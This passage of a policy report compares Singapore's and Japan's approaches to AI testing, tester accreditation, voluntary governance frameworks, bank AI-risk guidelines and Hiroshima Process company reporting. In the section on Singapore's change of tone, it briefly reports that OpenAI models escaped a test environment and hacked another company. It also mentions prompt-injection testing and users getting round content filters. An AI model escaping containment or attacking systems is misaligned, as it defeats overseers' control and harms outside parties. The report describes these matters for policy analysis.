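### The sandbox since July 2025

Singapore made the pilot permanent in July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, with similar rules. Tests run on the deployer's or tester's own systems because the sandbox does not supply computers or a software environment. Participants publish how they tested, how much work it took and what went wrong, but not the scores. Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses.

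The Foundation doesn't charge for guidance or introductions, but testers may charge their clients. At the launch, IMDA and the Foundation were still working on a subsidy to cover part of the deployer's bill. One criterion for the subsidy would be that the tests are done in Singapore, which suggests that the government also wanted to attract testing firms.

The sandbox's one new condition is that a test should add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know. In July 2025, a test could do this by covering an AI agent or an industry that the pilot had missed, or by using a more automated method. The condition makes sense for a government collecting lessons, but it's awkward for building a market, because the tenth bank with an ordinary chatbot needs a test as much as the first did, even though that test would teach IMDA almost nothing.

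In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places. This total appears to include the pilot, because Md Nur, in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, starts the count in February 2025, and the pilot's 17 applications and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. If so, the sandbox itself added only 13 in about ten months.

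The new group was more varied, and some of its applications were riskier. It included a hiring agent, an accounting application that uses agents, a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support. Changi General Hospital came back with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. NCS and Fourtitude also returned, and all three used a different tester from the first time. Their return is a small sign of continuing demand, though it is not public whether they paid.

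The sandbox's 13 tests don't provide much work for the eight testing firms that shared them. At 100 hours each, the tests would take 1,300 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee, and the deployers' staff would do some of that. A few tests may have taken far longer, and the firms have other clients, but the sandbox alone could not keep them in business. Through it, they can meet customers and get a public case study.

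### How Singapore accredits testers

Participants in the pilot had asked for accreditation. Some also wanted different testers to reach the same result when they examined the same system. In May 2026 the government announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, and on 14 October the Foundation launched it with five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out what it planned to check:

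- **Technical competence.** The Foundation compares each testing service that a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit.
- **Good standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Finances.** It has to be financially sustainable.
- **Operations.** It needs the staff and capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope.** What it says it does must match what it can do.

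The financial check is useful because a bank may need the same firm to repeat a test next year, and because a tester that depends on one client for survival will find it hard to give that client bad news. The commitment to Singapore serves the government's wish for a local industry, but it does not show whether a tester is competent.

Accreditation covers specific competencies. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system. A firm might be good at getting chatbots to leak data but have no experience with agents that make payments. News reports of the launch named the five firms but did not list their competencies, so a buyer should ask for the exact scope of a firm's accreditation before signing a contract.

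The accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply again. This short period is reasonable because methods in this field can go out of date within a year, and it lets the Foundation raise its requirements. The Foundation charges no fees, which helps small firms and removes one common reason for an accreditor to be lenient.

The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. A test covers the risks that the client and tester agreed on, in the version tested. If a bank later connects its chatbot to a new payment service, the old report doesn't cover the connection.

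All five firms had taken part in the pilot. They tested nine of its 17 applications and nine of the 13 in the next group, or 18 of the 30. It's natural that experienced firms came first, because the Foundation had more evidence about them than about newcomers. But newcomers may struggle to build a track record without accreditation, which is itself harder to get without one. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young had also shown early interest but were not among the first five. Nobody has said publicly whether they applied. Ng encouraged more experienced firms to apply.

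### One foundation in several roles

The Foundation writes testing tools, runs the sandbox, introduces testers to customers and decides which testers to accredit. Its owner, IMDA, wrote the guide that the Foundation uses as a standard, and also wants more companies to adopt AI. Both would look better with more accredited firms and satisfied clients, and would be embarrassed if a firm they had promoted turned out to be careless.

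Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Verify testing ecosystem* lists Resaro among the Foundation's nine premier members, who set its direction. The list comes from an outside website and may be out of date. If it's correct, the Foundation has accredited a company that helps direct it, which makes the situation more awkward. Resaro may well have earned its accreditation, but outsiders have no way to check.

Some safeguards exist. The Foundation is not-for-profit, publishes its broad criteria and earns no fees from the firms. Sandbox testers don't have to use the Foundation's software, so it can't easily favour its own products there. Accreditation expires unless the firm renews it, which is simpler than revoking it.

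The Foundation's description of the process, published before the launch, also listed no outside assessor, no rule for conflicts of interest and no way for a rejected firm to appeal. The Foundation called the process independent. It is independent of the applying firm, which doesn't assess itself, but not of IMDA.

Singapore already has a more conventional arrangement for AI management systems. The Singapore Accreditation Council accredits the bodies that certify companies under the relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and assesses them against international standards written for certifiers, according to its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. The Council could take over the accreditation of AI testers, or at least review the Foundation's decisions. Buyers can also look abroad to CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit that has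 opened its own accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI, as Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reported.

The current arrangement is defensible. In 2025 hardly anyone had experience of judging AI testers, and the Foundation had closely observed 17 tests. A separate accreditor would have had to learn the subject first, and there was no finished international standard for it to apply. Enterprise Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing methods, which could eventually replace IMDA's guide as the basis for judging testers.

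The bigger weakness is that the Foundation doesn't routinely see results from the sandbox. It can study a firm's methods and whatever evidence the firm provides, but it can't tell from the sandbox whether the firm overlooked a leak. Other fields address this problem by sending identical samples to many laboratories. The Foundation could build a chatbot with 20 hidden faults, give it to all five firms and count how many each one finds. This would also address the concern of participants who wanted two testers to reach the same result. If the Foundation published the scores, the bank from the beginning of this section could use them to decide whether to pay S$40,000 instead of S$10,000.

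### Japan's route through certification

Japan's approach to outside checks is based on conformity assessment, the long-established system of testing, inspection and certification. One body writes a standard, a certifier checks companies or products against it, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Manufacturers know this system well, and it separates the roles that Singapore's Foundation combines.

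The available standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Japan issued its own edition, JIS Q 42001, in 2025, so companies and auditors can work from a Japanese text. But a certificate under the standard covers only how a company manages AI. A hospital would learn little from it about whether its application misreads polyp counts, and it wouldn't help the hospital choose a testing firm.

J-AISI wants to go beyond management systems, and its conformity assessment group has studied joint certification of people and machines. In a factory, for example, a robot may be safe next to a trained worker who stays behind a marked line but dangerous next to a visitor who doesn't know what the line is for. A certificate for the robot alone would not account for this difference, so the certifier would also have to look at the training and the layout of the workplace.

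METI's plan gives J-AISI until March 2027 to produce a scheme for certifying AI systems. Before the scheme can work, Japan also has to make harder decisions about which bodies may issue certificates, who accredits those bodies, how long a certificate lasts and what happens when a supplier changes the model.

Certification also needs a pass mark. J-AISI could leave one out of its own evaluation tool, but a certifier must either issue or refuse a certificate. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each use, such as medical summaries or customer service, but someone would have to write and defend each one.

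| | Singapore's tester accreditation | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification of AI systems planned in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets approval | A testing firm, for specific services | A company's management of AI | An AI system |
| Who decides | AI Verify Foundation | A certifier, which an accreditation body can check | Not yet settled in METI's plan |
| What a buyer learns | The firm appears able to do a certain kind of test | The company has procedures for AI risks | The system met a set standard when the certifier checked it |
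| Stage | Five firms since October 2026 | In use in both countries | Survey and scheme design, to March 2027 |

Singapore had its first accredited testers five months after announcing the program. It could move quickly because it let each tester and client decide what score is good enough, which is the hardest question. Japan is trying to answer that question first. If it succeeds, buyers will get a more useful document than a list of approved firms, but certifiers will need competent testers, and Japan will also need a way to recognise them.

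## Voluntary frameworks and the laws behind them

Neither Singapore nor Japan has a general law that requires companies to test their AI or hire an accredited tester. Both governments publish frameworks that describe good practice, and a company that ignores one faces no penalty for that alone. It can still face action from a privacy regulator, a banking supervisor or an important customer, often under rules not written for AI.

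### Singapore's three model frameworks

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. A briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, calls it the framework for "traditional AI". The framework covers a company's internal governance, management of data and models, and communication with customers, as well as how much people should be involved in decisions.

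The last of these is the most practical. A company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It then decides whether a person should approve each decision, supervise and step in when necessary, or let the system act on its own. A shop can let software recommend shoes without supervision, but a hospital that uses software to suggest diagnoses needs a doctor to decide.

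The second framework, from May 2024, deals with generative AI. Its nine areas include incident reporting, security, outside testing and ways to trace where content came from. Much of it concerns model developers and governments, so a company that only rents a model will find less in it to act on.

The third framework covers AI agents. Teo, who heads the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presented it as a world first. IMDA revised the framework four months later after feedback from more than 60 companies.

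The revised text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. For example, a travel agency's agent for handling cancelled flights can't cancel the wrong ticket if it can only read bookings, however freely it plans. If it can also rebook and pay, the agency might require an employee to approve any payment above S$500.

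IMDA also wants the agency to name the people responsible for the agent, test it before launch, release it gradually and monitor it. Customers should know what the agent can do and which data it can access.

Human approval can become a formality. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, and suggests monitoring how often employees overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. If someone at the travel agency approves 400 payments in a row, each within two seconds, the approval step probably provides no protection. IMDA concedes that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale.

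A company can ignore all three frameworks without breaking any law. But it remains legally accountable for what its agents do, as Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out. If the travel agency's agent charges a customer twice, the agency has to return the extra money even though its software made the mistake. A court might also use the agentic AI framework to judge what a careful company would have done.

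### An information card for chatbots

On 20 July 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, IMDA published voluntary guidelines for telling consumers about the chatbots they use. The company puts the main facts on one plain-language card. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026) lists four topics:

- what the chatbot can and can't do
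- how the company keeps it safe and reliable
- how the company uses and protects data
- where users can report a problem

IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* covers applications but not the underlying models, because most consumers use generative AI through an application. This suits a country that imports its models, since a local bank can describe its own chatbot without waiting for disclosures from an American developer.

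Teo compared the card to a medicine label. Medicine labels are compulsory and regulators check them, whereas IMDA "strongly" encourages companies to answer the four questions but does not require it. Once a company has published a card, though, customers can hold it to what it wrote, and a false statement could breach consumer protection law.

Google, Meta, DBS Bank, OCBC Bank, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe were to introduce cards within 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*, which gives them until about July 2027. These are large organisations with reputations to protect, so their cards will be weak evidence of whether a small company with a risky chatbot would publish one. Goh (2026) had reported in June, in *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*, that the scheme would start as a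 voluntary one. Teo has left open whether it will stay voluntary.

### What the financial regulator expects of banks

Singapore's financial firms face more pressure. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Under these principles, a firm is responsible for the models it buys as well as those it builds, and should hold automated decisions to at least the same ethical standard as human ones. Customers should have a way to appeal.

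MAS has added detailed guidelines on managing AI risk. It consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. In March 2026, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms published a handbook to help companies apply the ideas. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI, with two deadlines.

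According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems by 7 October 2027. They should meet those on controls over the life of an AI system, and on the skills and resources to run it, by 7 October 2028. A bank with a customer chatbot should therefore make its board and managers responsible for the risk by the first date, and have controls working by the second that cover the chatbot from development to retirement. How much it does depends on how much harm the chatbot could cause.

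Breaking MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS can consider a firm's record of following them when it assesses how risky the firm is. Because MAS also licenses and inspects these firms, a bank that ignores its guidelines has to explain itself to its supervisor, whereas a bank that ignores an IMDA framework may face no follow-up.

These guidelines probably give companies a stronger reason to test AI than anything else either country has issued. They may also create regular work for Singapore's accredited testers, though a bank could do the testing itself. Guidance on agents is less settled, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs.

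### Japan's guidelines for three roles

Japan divides responsibilities by role, while Singapore has a separate framework for each kind of technology. Japan's economy and communications ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging three older sets of guidance. They issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026.

The guidelines have ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. They then assign tasks to three kinds of business. An insurer that uses AI to sort claims could involve all three:

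| Role | In the insurance example | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the language model | Collect data lawfully, look for bias, test the model and document its limits |
| Provider | The software firm that turns the model into a claims tool | Build in safeguards, explain proper use and watch for faults after launch |
| Business user | The insurer | Use the tool as intended, take care with personal data and keep people responsible for decisions |

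One company can have several roles. For example, an insurer that connects a rented model to its own records and offers customers a chatbot becomes a provider too. Consumers have no tasks under the guidelines. Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the international code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process.

The division shows a company that depends on imported models what to ask its supplier for. The insurer can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the software firm which tests the firm ran and what the developer disclosed. A developer abroad can still refuse to answer, and the guidelines give the insurer no way to compel it. The insurer also faces no fine for ignoring the guidelines.

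### A promotion law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage the development and use of AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a basic plan.

Under Article 7 of the Act, a business that uses AI, or offers products built with it, only has to try to become more efficient and create new industries, but it must cooperate with national and local government measures. The Act doesn't specify what cooperation involves, and a company that refuses faces no fine.

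Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. If an app turns photographs of schoolchildren into sexual images, the government can gather information about the app, analyse how it violated people's rights and work out a response. It can then give the company guidance or advice, provide information or take "other necessary measures", a phrase that probably allows it to name the company publicly. Officials need another law, such as the criminal law on child sexual abuse images, to search an office, order changes to a model or take the app offline.

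Guidance can have more effect in Japan than would be expected from a law without fines. Companies there are used to following informal requests from ministries, partly because they will need the same officials' goodwill later. A foreign developer with no office in Tokyo has less reason to comply, which is a serious weakness in the law because Japan imports its frontier models.

Japan's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 assigns tasks to the government and almost none to companies. Its four themes are using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. Companies can disregard this plan and the second one, from July 2026, but both influence public spending and what ministries will ask for next.

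### Where the pressure comes from

Ordinary law already covers much of the harm that AI can do. If a bank's chatbot leaks balances because the bank protected its data badly, Singapore's privacy regulator can fine the bank up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. MDDI (2026) gave other examples in a written reply to parliament in July. An employer that screens applicants with AI will have to obey the coming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that involve AI. In Japan, the privacy regulator publicly warned OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive personal data without people's consent.

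Some laws regulate AI-generated content through the companies that distribute it. MDDI told parliament that Singapore's online safety codes require certain social media services and app stores to reduce users' exposure to harmful material, including AI-generated material. The codes can therefore affect the maker of an image tool even if it has never read an IMDA framework, because it needs app stores to distribute the tool.

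Sector regulators can put indirect pressure on foreign developers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank is accountable for AI in its services even if another company built or runs it. The bank therefore has a reason to demand test results, notice of model updates and the right to an outside audit. A small software supplier will probably agree in order to keep the customer, but a frontier developer with millions of users may offer only its standard terms. The bank would then have to rely on its own tests, set tighter limits on what the model can do, or find another supplier.

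Governments are also large customers and can set conditions in their contracts that no law imposes. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidelines in May 2025 on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. Singapore's agencies can test applications with the government's Litmus service, which has a default pass mark. Contract conditions apply only to companies that sell to the government, and they work only if officials check the answers suppliers give.

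Publicity can put pressure on well-known brands. An airline that promised a chatbot card would be embarrassed to miss the deadline, and a company that is publicly named may lose customers. Publicity is less effective against anonymous developers, who can close one app and open another.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Singapore's government has defended voluntary rules mainly by arguing that the tests aren't ready. In February 2026 a member of parliament, Cai Yinzhou, asked whether Singapore would make content filters and watermarks compulsory, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that policy would follow as they matured. This is a good reason not to set a legal pass mark. If a law relied on a weak benchmark, companies would train their models to pass it and could then call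 those models safe.

Even without a perfect benchmark, a government can require companies to report serious accidents, keep their test records or tell people that they are talking to a machine.

Another argument for guidance is that officials can revise it quickly. IMDA revised its framework for AI agents in four months, faster than most parliaments amend a law. But a law can state a general duty and leave the details to guidance that officials update. MAS already writes expectations broadly enough to cover both a credit model and an AI agent.

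The ministry's third argument is that existing laws cover many AI risks. They do, but they usually apply after the harm has happened, and only if someone notices it. A job applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that software was involved. The employer might have found the bias by testing the software, but no law required it to.

Critics can also object that voluntary rules have the least effect on the companies that most need them. A large bank has a compliance department that reads frameworks, while a start-up selling companion chatbots to teenagers may not know they exist. Singapore's government replies that it legislates against particular harms when existing measures fall short, as it did when it passed a law against digitally manipulated content showing election candidates. This approach works for harms that people can foresee, such as fake election videos, but it is less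 reassuring when an AI agent fails in a way nobody expected.

MDDI's replies to two questions do not specify when voluntary rules would become compulsory. Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, asked in May what would trigger enforceable standards for agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) said it would monitor how sectors used agents and adjust the framework, but named no trigger. Cai asked a similar question in August, and MDDI (2026) referred him to its July reply. That reply lists three considerations, without thresholds: how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work.

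A fixed trigger has drawbacks too. If the rule applied to agents that can spend more than S$10,000, companies would cap their agents' spending at S$9,999 to avoid it. But under the current vague approach, a company can't judge whether testing now will save it money later. The July reply partly defends this approach on the grounds that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for later policy. For that to work, regulators have to find out what companies did, and the model frameworks don't require companies to report anything.

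On balance, the government has good reason to wait before setting pass marks, but little reason to wait before requiring accident reports. It would also learn from compulsory reports which of its voluntary rules were failing.

### Singapore's change of tone

Singapore's leaders began to talk differently about AI in August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called such developments unsettling in his National Day Rally speech on 23 August. *NDR 2026* (Leow, 2026) reported the speech under a headline about the need for new rules on AI and social media safety.

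Wong's plans for AI were softer than the headline and relied on cooperation. Singapore would "build coalitions around practical safeguards" and keep seeking common ground with other countries on rules. In the same speech, Wong was much firmer about social media platforms, which will have to verify that users meet the minimum age and may face further restrictions if their safeguards fall short.

On 17 September Teo went further and compared AI to aviation, which depends on thousands of standards and regulations, from how companies build aircraft to how they manage airports. Teo wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, noted that Teo's comments came amid calls from leading developers to slow AI progress. Teo's more modest immediate plans were better tests, a stronger ability to evaluate advanced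 models, and practical guidance for companies.

Teo criticised AI companies more sharply on 2 October. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) reported the minister's view that malicious users can get around content filters, identity checks and pre-release testing by switching to openly available models. Chee's *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (2026) listed stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI among the layers Teo wanted. The point about open models also applies to regulation, because rules for companies do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

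Four days later, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems grew more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). On 7 October, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for AI agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). Another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, told parliament on 4 November that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

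This is a real change, because in February the ministry had mainly explained why it was too early to act. But the ministers described studies, reviews and partnerships, and did not announce an AI bill.

| Measure | Status | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's model frameworks and chatbot card | Published and voluntary | No penalty |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Final since October 2026, with deadlines in October 2027 and October 2028 | No fine, but MAS may rate the firm as riskier |
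| Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses in Singapore | Under study | Undecided |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Version 1.2, voluntary | No penalty |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force since 2025 | Investigation, guidance or advice, but no fine |
| New duties for providers of highly capable AI in Japan | Draft that a government working group discussed in November 2026 | Orders with penalties, if parliament agrees |

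The two items still under discussion concern different dangers. Japan's draft is based on capability, so it might cover an American frontier developer but not a small firm with a badly designed medical chatbot. Singapore is looking at high-risk uses, which could include the medical chatbot but may not cover the frontier developer.

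## Company reporting under the Hiroshima Process, framework mappings and standards

A company that sells the same chatbot in Japan, Singapore and the United States faces three sets of voluntary guidance that make similar recommendations in different terms. It can follow all three, but it may have to write up the same test three times. Japan responded with an international code of conduct that companies in the G7 and beyond could report on. Singapore put more effort into mapping its own framework to others. Both countries also help write international standards, which could eventually make much of the mapping unnecessary.

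### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, while it chaired the G7. On 30 October, G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists the code's eleven actions. Under the code, developers should identify risks, watch for weaknesses after release, secure their systems and safeguard the data that go into them. They should report publicly on their systems, share information, set up internal risk management and help people recognise AI-generated content. They should also invest in safety research, use AI on global problems and support technical standards.

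The actions are broad enough that two companies could follow the same one very differently. One developer might spend a week red teaming before a release and another six months, and both could say they had looked for risks.

This breadth helps explain how seven governments agreed on a text in five months. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code builds on and closely matches G7 members' existing policies. In June 2025 CAIDP welcomed the process but urged G7 leaders to turn its principles into enforceable law.

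### How companies report

In March 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor whether companies applied the code. The job went to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects data and writes policy advice. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and opened the reporting framework in February 2025.

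The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and protects information
- what it publishes about its advanced systems
- who is responsible for AI inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents
- how it tells people that content comes from AI
- what research on safety it does or pays for
- how its work benefits society

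Developers, companies that build on other people's models, and deployers can take part if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI principles. They choose how much to write.

The OECD publishes each report in full and states that it does not review or verify the contents. Taking part also doesn't certify that a company follows the code. If a company writes that it red-teams every model before release, readers can't confirm this from the report.

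The OECD's list of reports gives these totals by country:

| Country | First round, published in 2025 | Latest round, 2 October to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

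The jump in France probably happened because the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris in May 2026, while France chaired the G7. Japan, which started the process, had supplied the most reports in the first round. Companies seem to report when their own government promotes the framework. That is encouraging for governments that want to promote it, but it doesn't suggest that customers are demanding the reports.

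Version 2.0 is simpler and has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers. When it came out, OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. By the end of November, 21 of them had published a report. Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Mistral AI were among those that had not, though the OECD accepts reports at any time and some may be late. Another 14 organisations, including Anthropic and NTT, reported without being on the list.

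Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations had reported again, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the framework has kept several of the developers that matter most for safety. Meta, which helped design the framework, has not reported in either round, and neither has any organisation from Singapore.

### New practices or old documents

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed the first 20 reports and found that many organisations used red teaming, and that those with highly capable models had set thresholds at which extra safeguards apply. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI. Watermarks and similar technical labels were much rarer, and mainly larger firms were trying them. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, whereas those that sell to other businesses disclosed more through contracts.

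The company reports are useful for learning what companies say they do, but they can't show that the Hiroshima code is the reason. A company that had red-teamed its models for years would give the same answer as one that started last month.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is based on 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed the framework or worked for companies and civil society groups. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links to outside material, and some gave links instead of answers. Developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, because they could point to policies and model documents they had already published.

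Most answers were general. Companies described red teaming but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score, and most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned. The questionnaire was partly to blame, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully in one line. A bank choosing between two model suppliers would learn almost nothing from "We test for data leaks before release" and a lot from "We made 2,000 attempts, 14 succeeded, and we delayed the release by a month", but it would seldom find an answer like the second.

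For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, seven of them Japanese and four American. Some organisations had mostly reorganised information already public, while others had to collect new internal data and write new documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to get the relevant departments to work together on the report, but many interviewees also said that reporting had helped departments coordinate and understand who was responsible for what.

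These people had written the reports, so they had some reason to think the work was worthwhile. Still, their account is plausible, because a legal department and an engineering team that have to agree on an answer may discover they have been making different assumptions. The resulting change in behaviour is in paperwork and coordination, and it falls well short of a new safety test.

Even where practices did change, other causes are likely. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. The prospect of a fine in Europe gives a company a much stronger reason to act than a voluntary questionnaire does.

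The first-round reports mostly restate existing policy, though some new internal work went into them. The second round is more informative because 16 organisations have now answered twice. If a company describes a kind of test in 2026 that was missing in 2025, and says when it began, readers can investigate the change. The new questionnaire makes such comparisons harder, since a new answer may only reflect a new question.

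Companies don't want their reports ranked. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to a meeting of participants in Tokyo, some objected strongly. Their objection is reasonable, because a company that admits to a failure could rank below one that admits nothing. But a careful company also gets little credit if outsiders can't distinguish its report from a vague one. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. That would let readers compare reports without a single score, and it would create work for the kind of testers that Singapore accredits.

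### What the Friends Group commits its members to

Japan also wanted backing from outside the G7, so in May 2024 it set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that support the spirit of the process. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions, along with 38 companies and other organisations in an attached Partners' Community (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The Cabinet Office's slides of April 2026 give an outdated figure of 56 countries and regions.

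Joining requires very little of a government, which doesn't have to adopt the code, pass a law or persuade any company to report. The group's action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary projects that members and partners offered to run. For example, the World Bank and Japan's communications ministry are to hold AI courses for members, and IMDA offered a workshop on making chatbots more transparent and a session on the risks of AI agents.

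Thirty-four of the 66 members attended the group's second in-person meeting in Tokyo that month, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Companies from only 11 countries have ever filed a report. The membership figure is therefore a fair measure of how many governments favor Japan's approach, or at least accept being associated with it, but it is a poor guide to how many companies follow the code.

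The group may still be worth having because it offers the ordinary benefits of diplomacy at little cost. A small country can get training and meet people from OpenAI or NTT without building its own institute, and Japan can discuss its ideas with governments outside the G7.

### How a framework mapping works

A framework mapping, which officials call a crosswalk, is a table that shows which items of one framework match those of another. The other framework is usually the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also voluntary and groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

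Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the eleven principles behind AI Verify have been matched to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima code. The Cabinet Office records that J-AISI has compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the American guidance.

The official tables are long, but a simplified example with two rows shows the idea.

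| National item | Matching NIST item | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify: test the model for fairness | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Compared the model's errors across groups of people |
| Japan's guidelines: a developer should look for bias | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Checked whether the training data left out some groups |

Mapping one framework to another saves companies paperwork. Suppose a company has documented 60 practices for an American customer, and 40 of them match checks in AI Verify. It can reuse the evidence for those 40 and concentrate on the rest. If each check would otherwise take two hours to write up, it saves 80 hours, or two weeks of one employee's time. Large companies that operate in many countries gain the most. Salesforce makes this case for the Hiroshima reports in OECD's *HAIP is transforming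 transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, arguing that they reduce fragmentation, though it is one of the companies that would benefit.

The two companies in the table did different work, so the Singaporean test and the Japanese check aren't equivalent, although both rows lead to the same American item. A model can make more mistakes about one group even when its training data look balanced, and a company that had checked only the data wouldn't know.

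As the earlier loan example showed, two tests can both measure a model's errors, yet the model can look perfect on one fairness metric and poor on the other. A mapping places both results under "fairness" but doesn't specify which metric a bank should have used, how many cases it needed or what score was good enough.

Matches can also work in only one direction, which a table with a single column for "matches" does not show. For example, a broad item such as "manage security risks" covers a narrow one such as "test whether hidden instructions in a document can take over the chatbot". Running the narrow test meets only a small part of the broad item, and a company may have met the broad item without ever running that test.

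A framework mapping does not oblige anyone to accept a foreign result. A hospital in Osaka can reject a Singaporean test report even if every heading in it has a Japanese equivalent. Mappings also go out of date. Singapore expanded AI Verify to generative AI in 2025, and Japan has revised its guidelines twice since 2024, so someone has to keep checking that the old matches still hold.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is trying to make framework mapping more consistent. It has proposed a "resource cross-walk", a standard procedure for comparing guides, datasets and other material, and planned to publish a discussion paper on it in March 2026. Two teams that map the same frameworks today could easily disagree about what counts as a match, so a common procedure would make their tables easier to trust. Countries would still need a shared test method to make the underlying tests the same.

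### Work in the international standards committee

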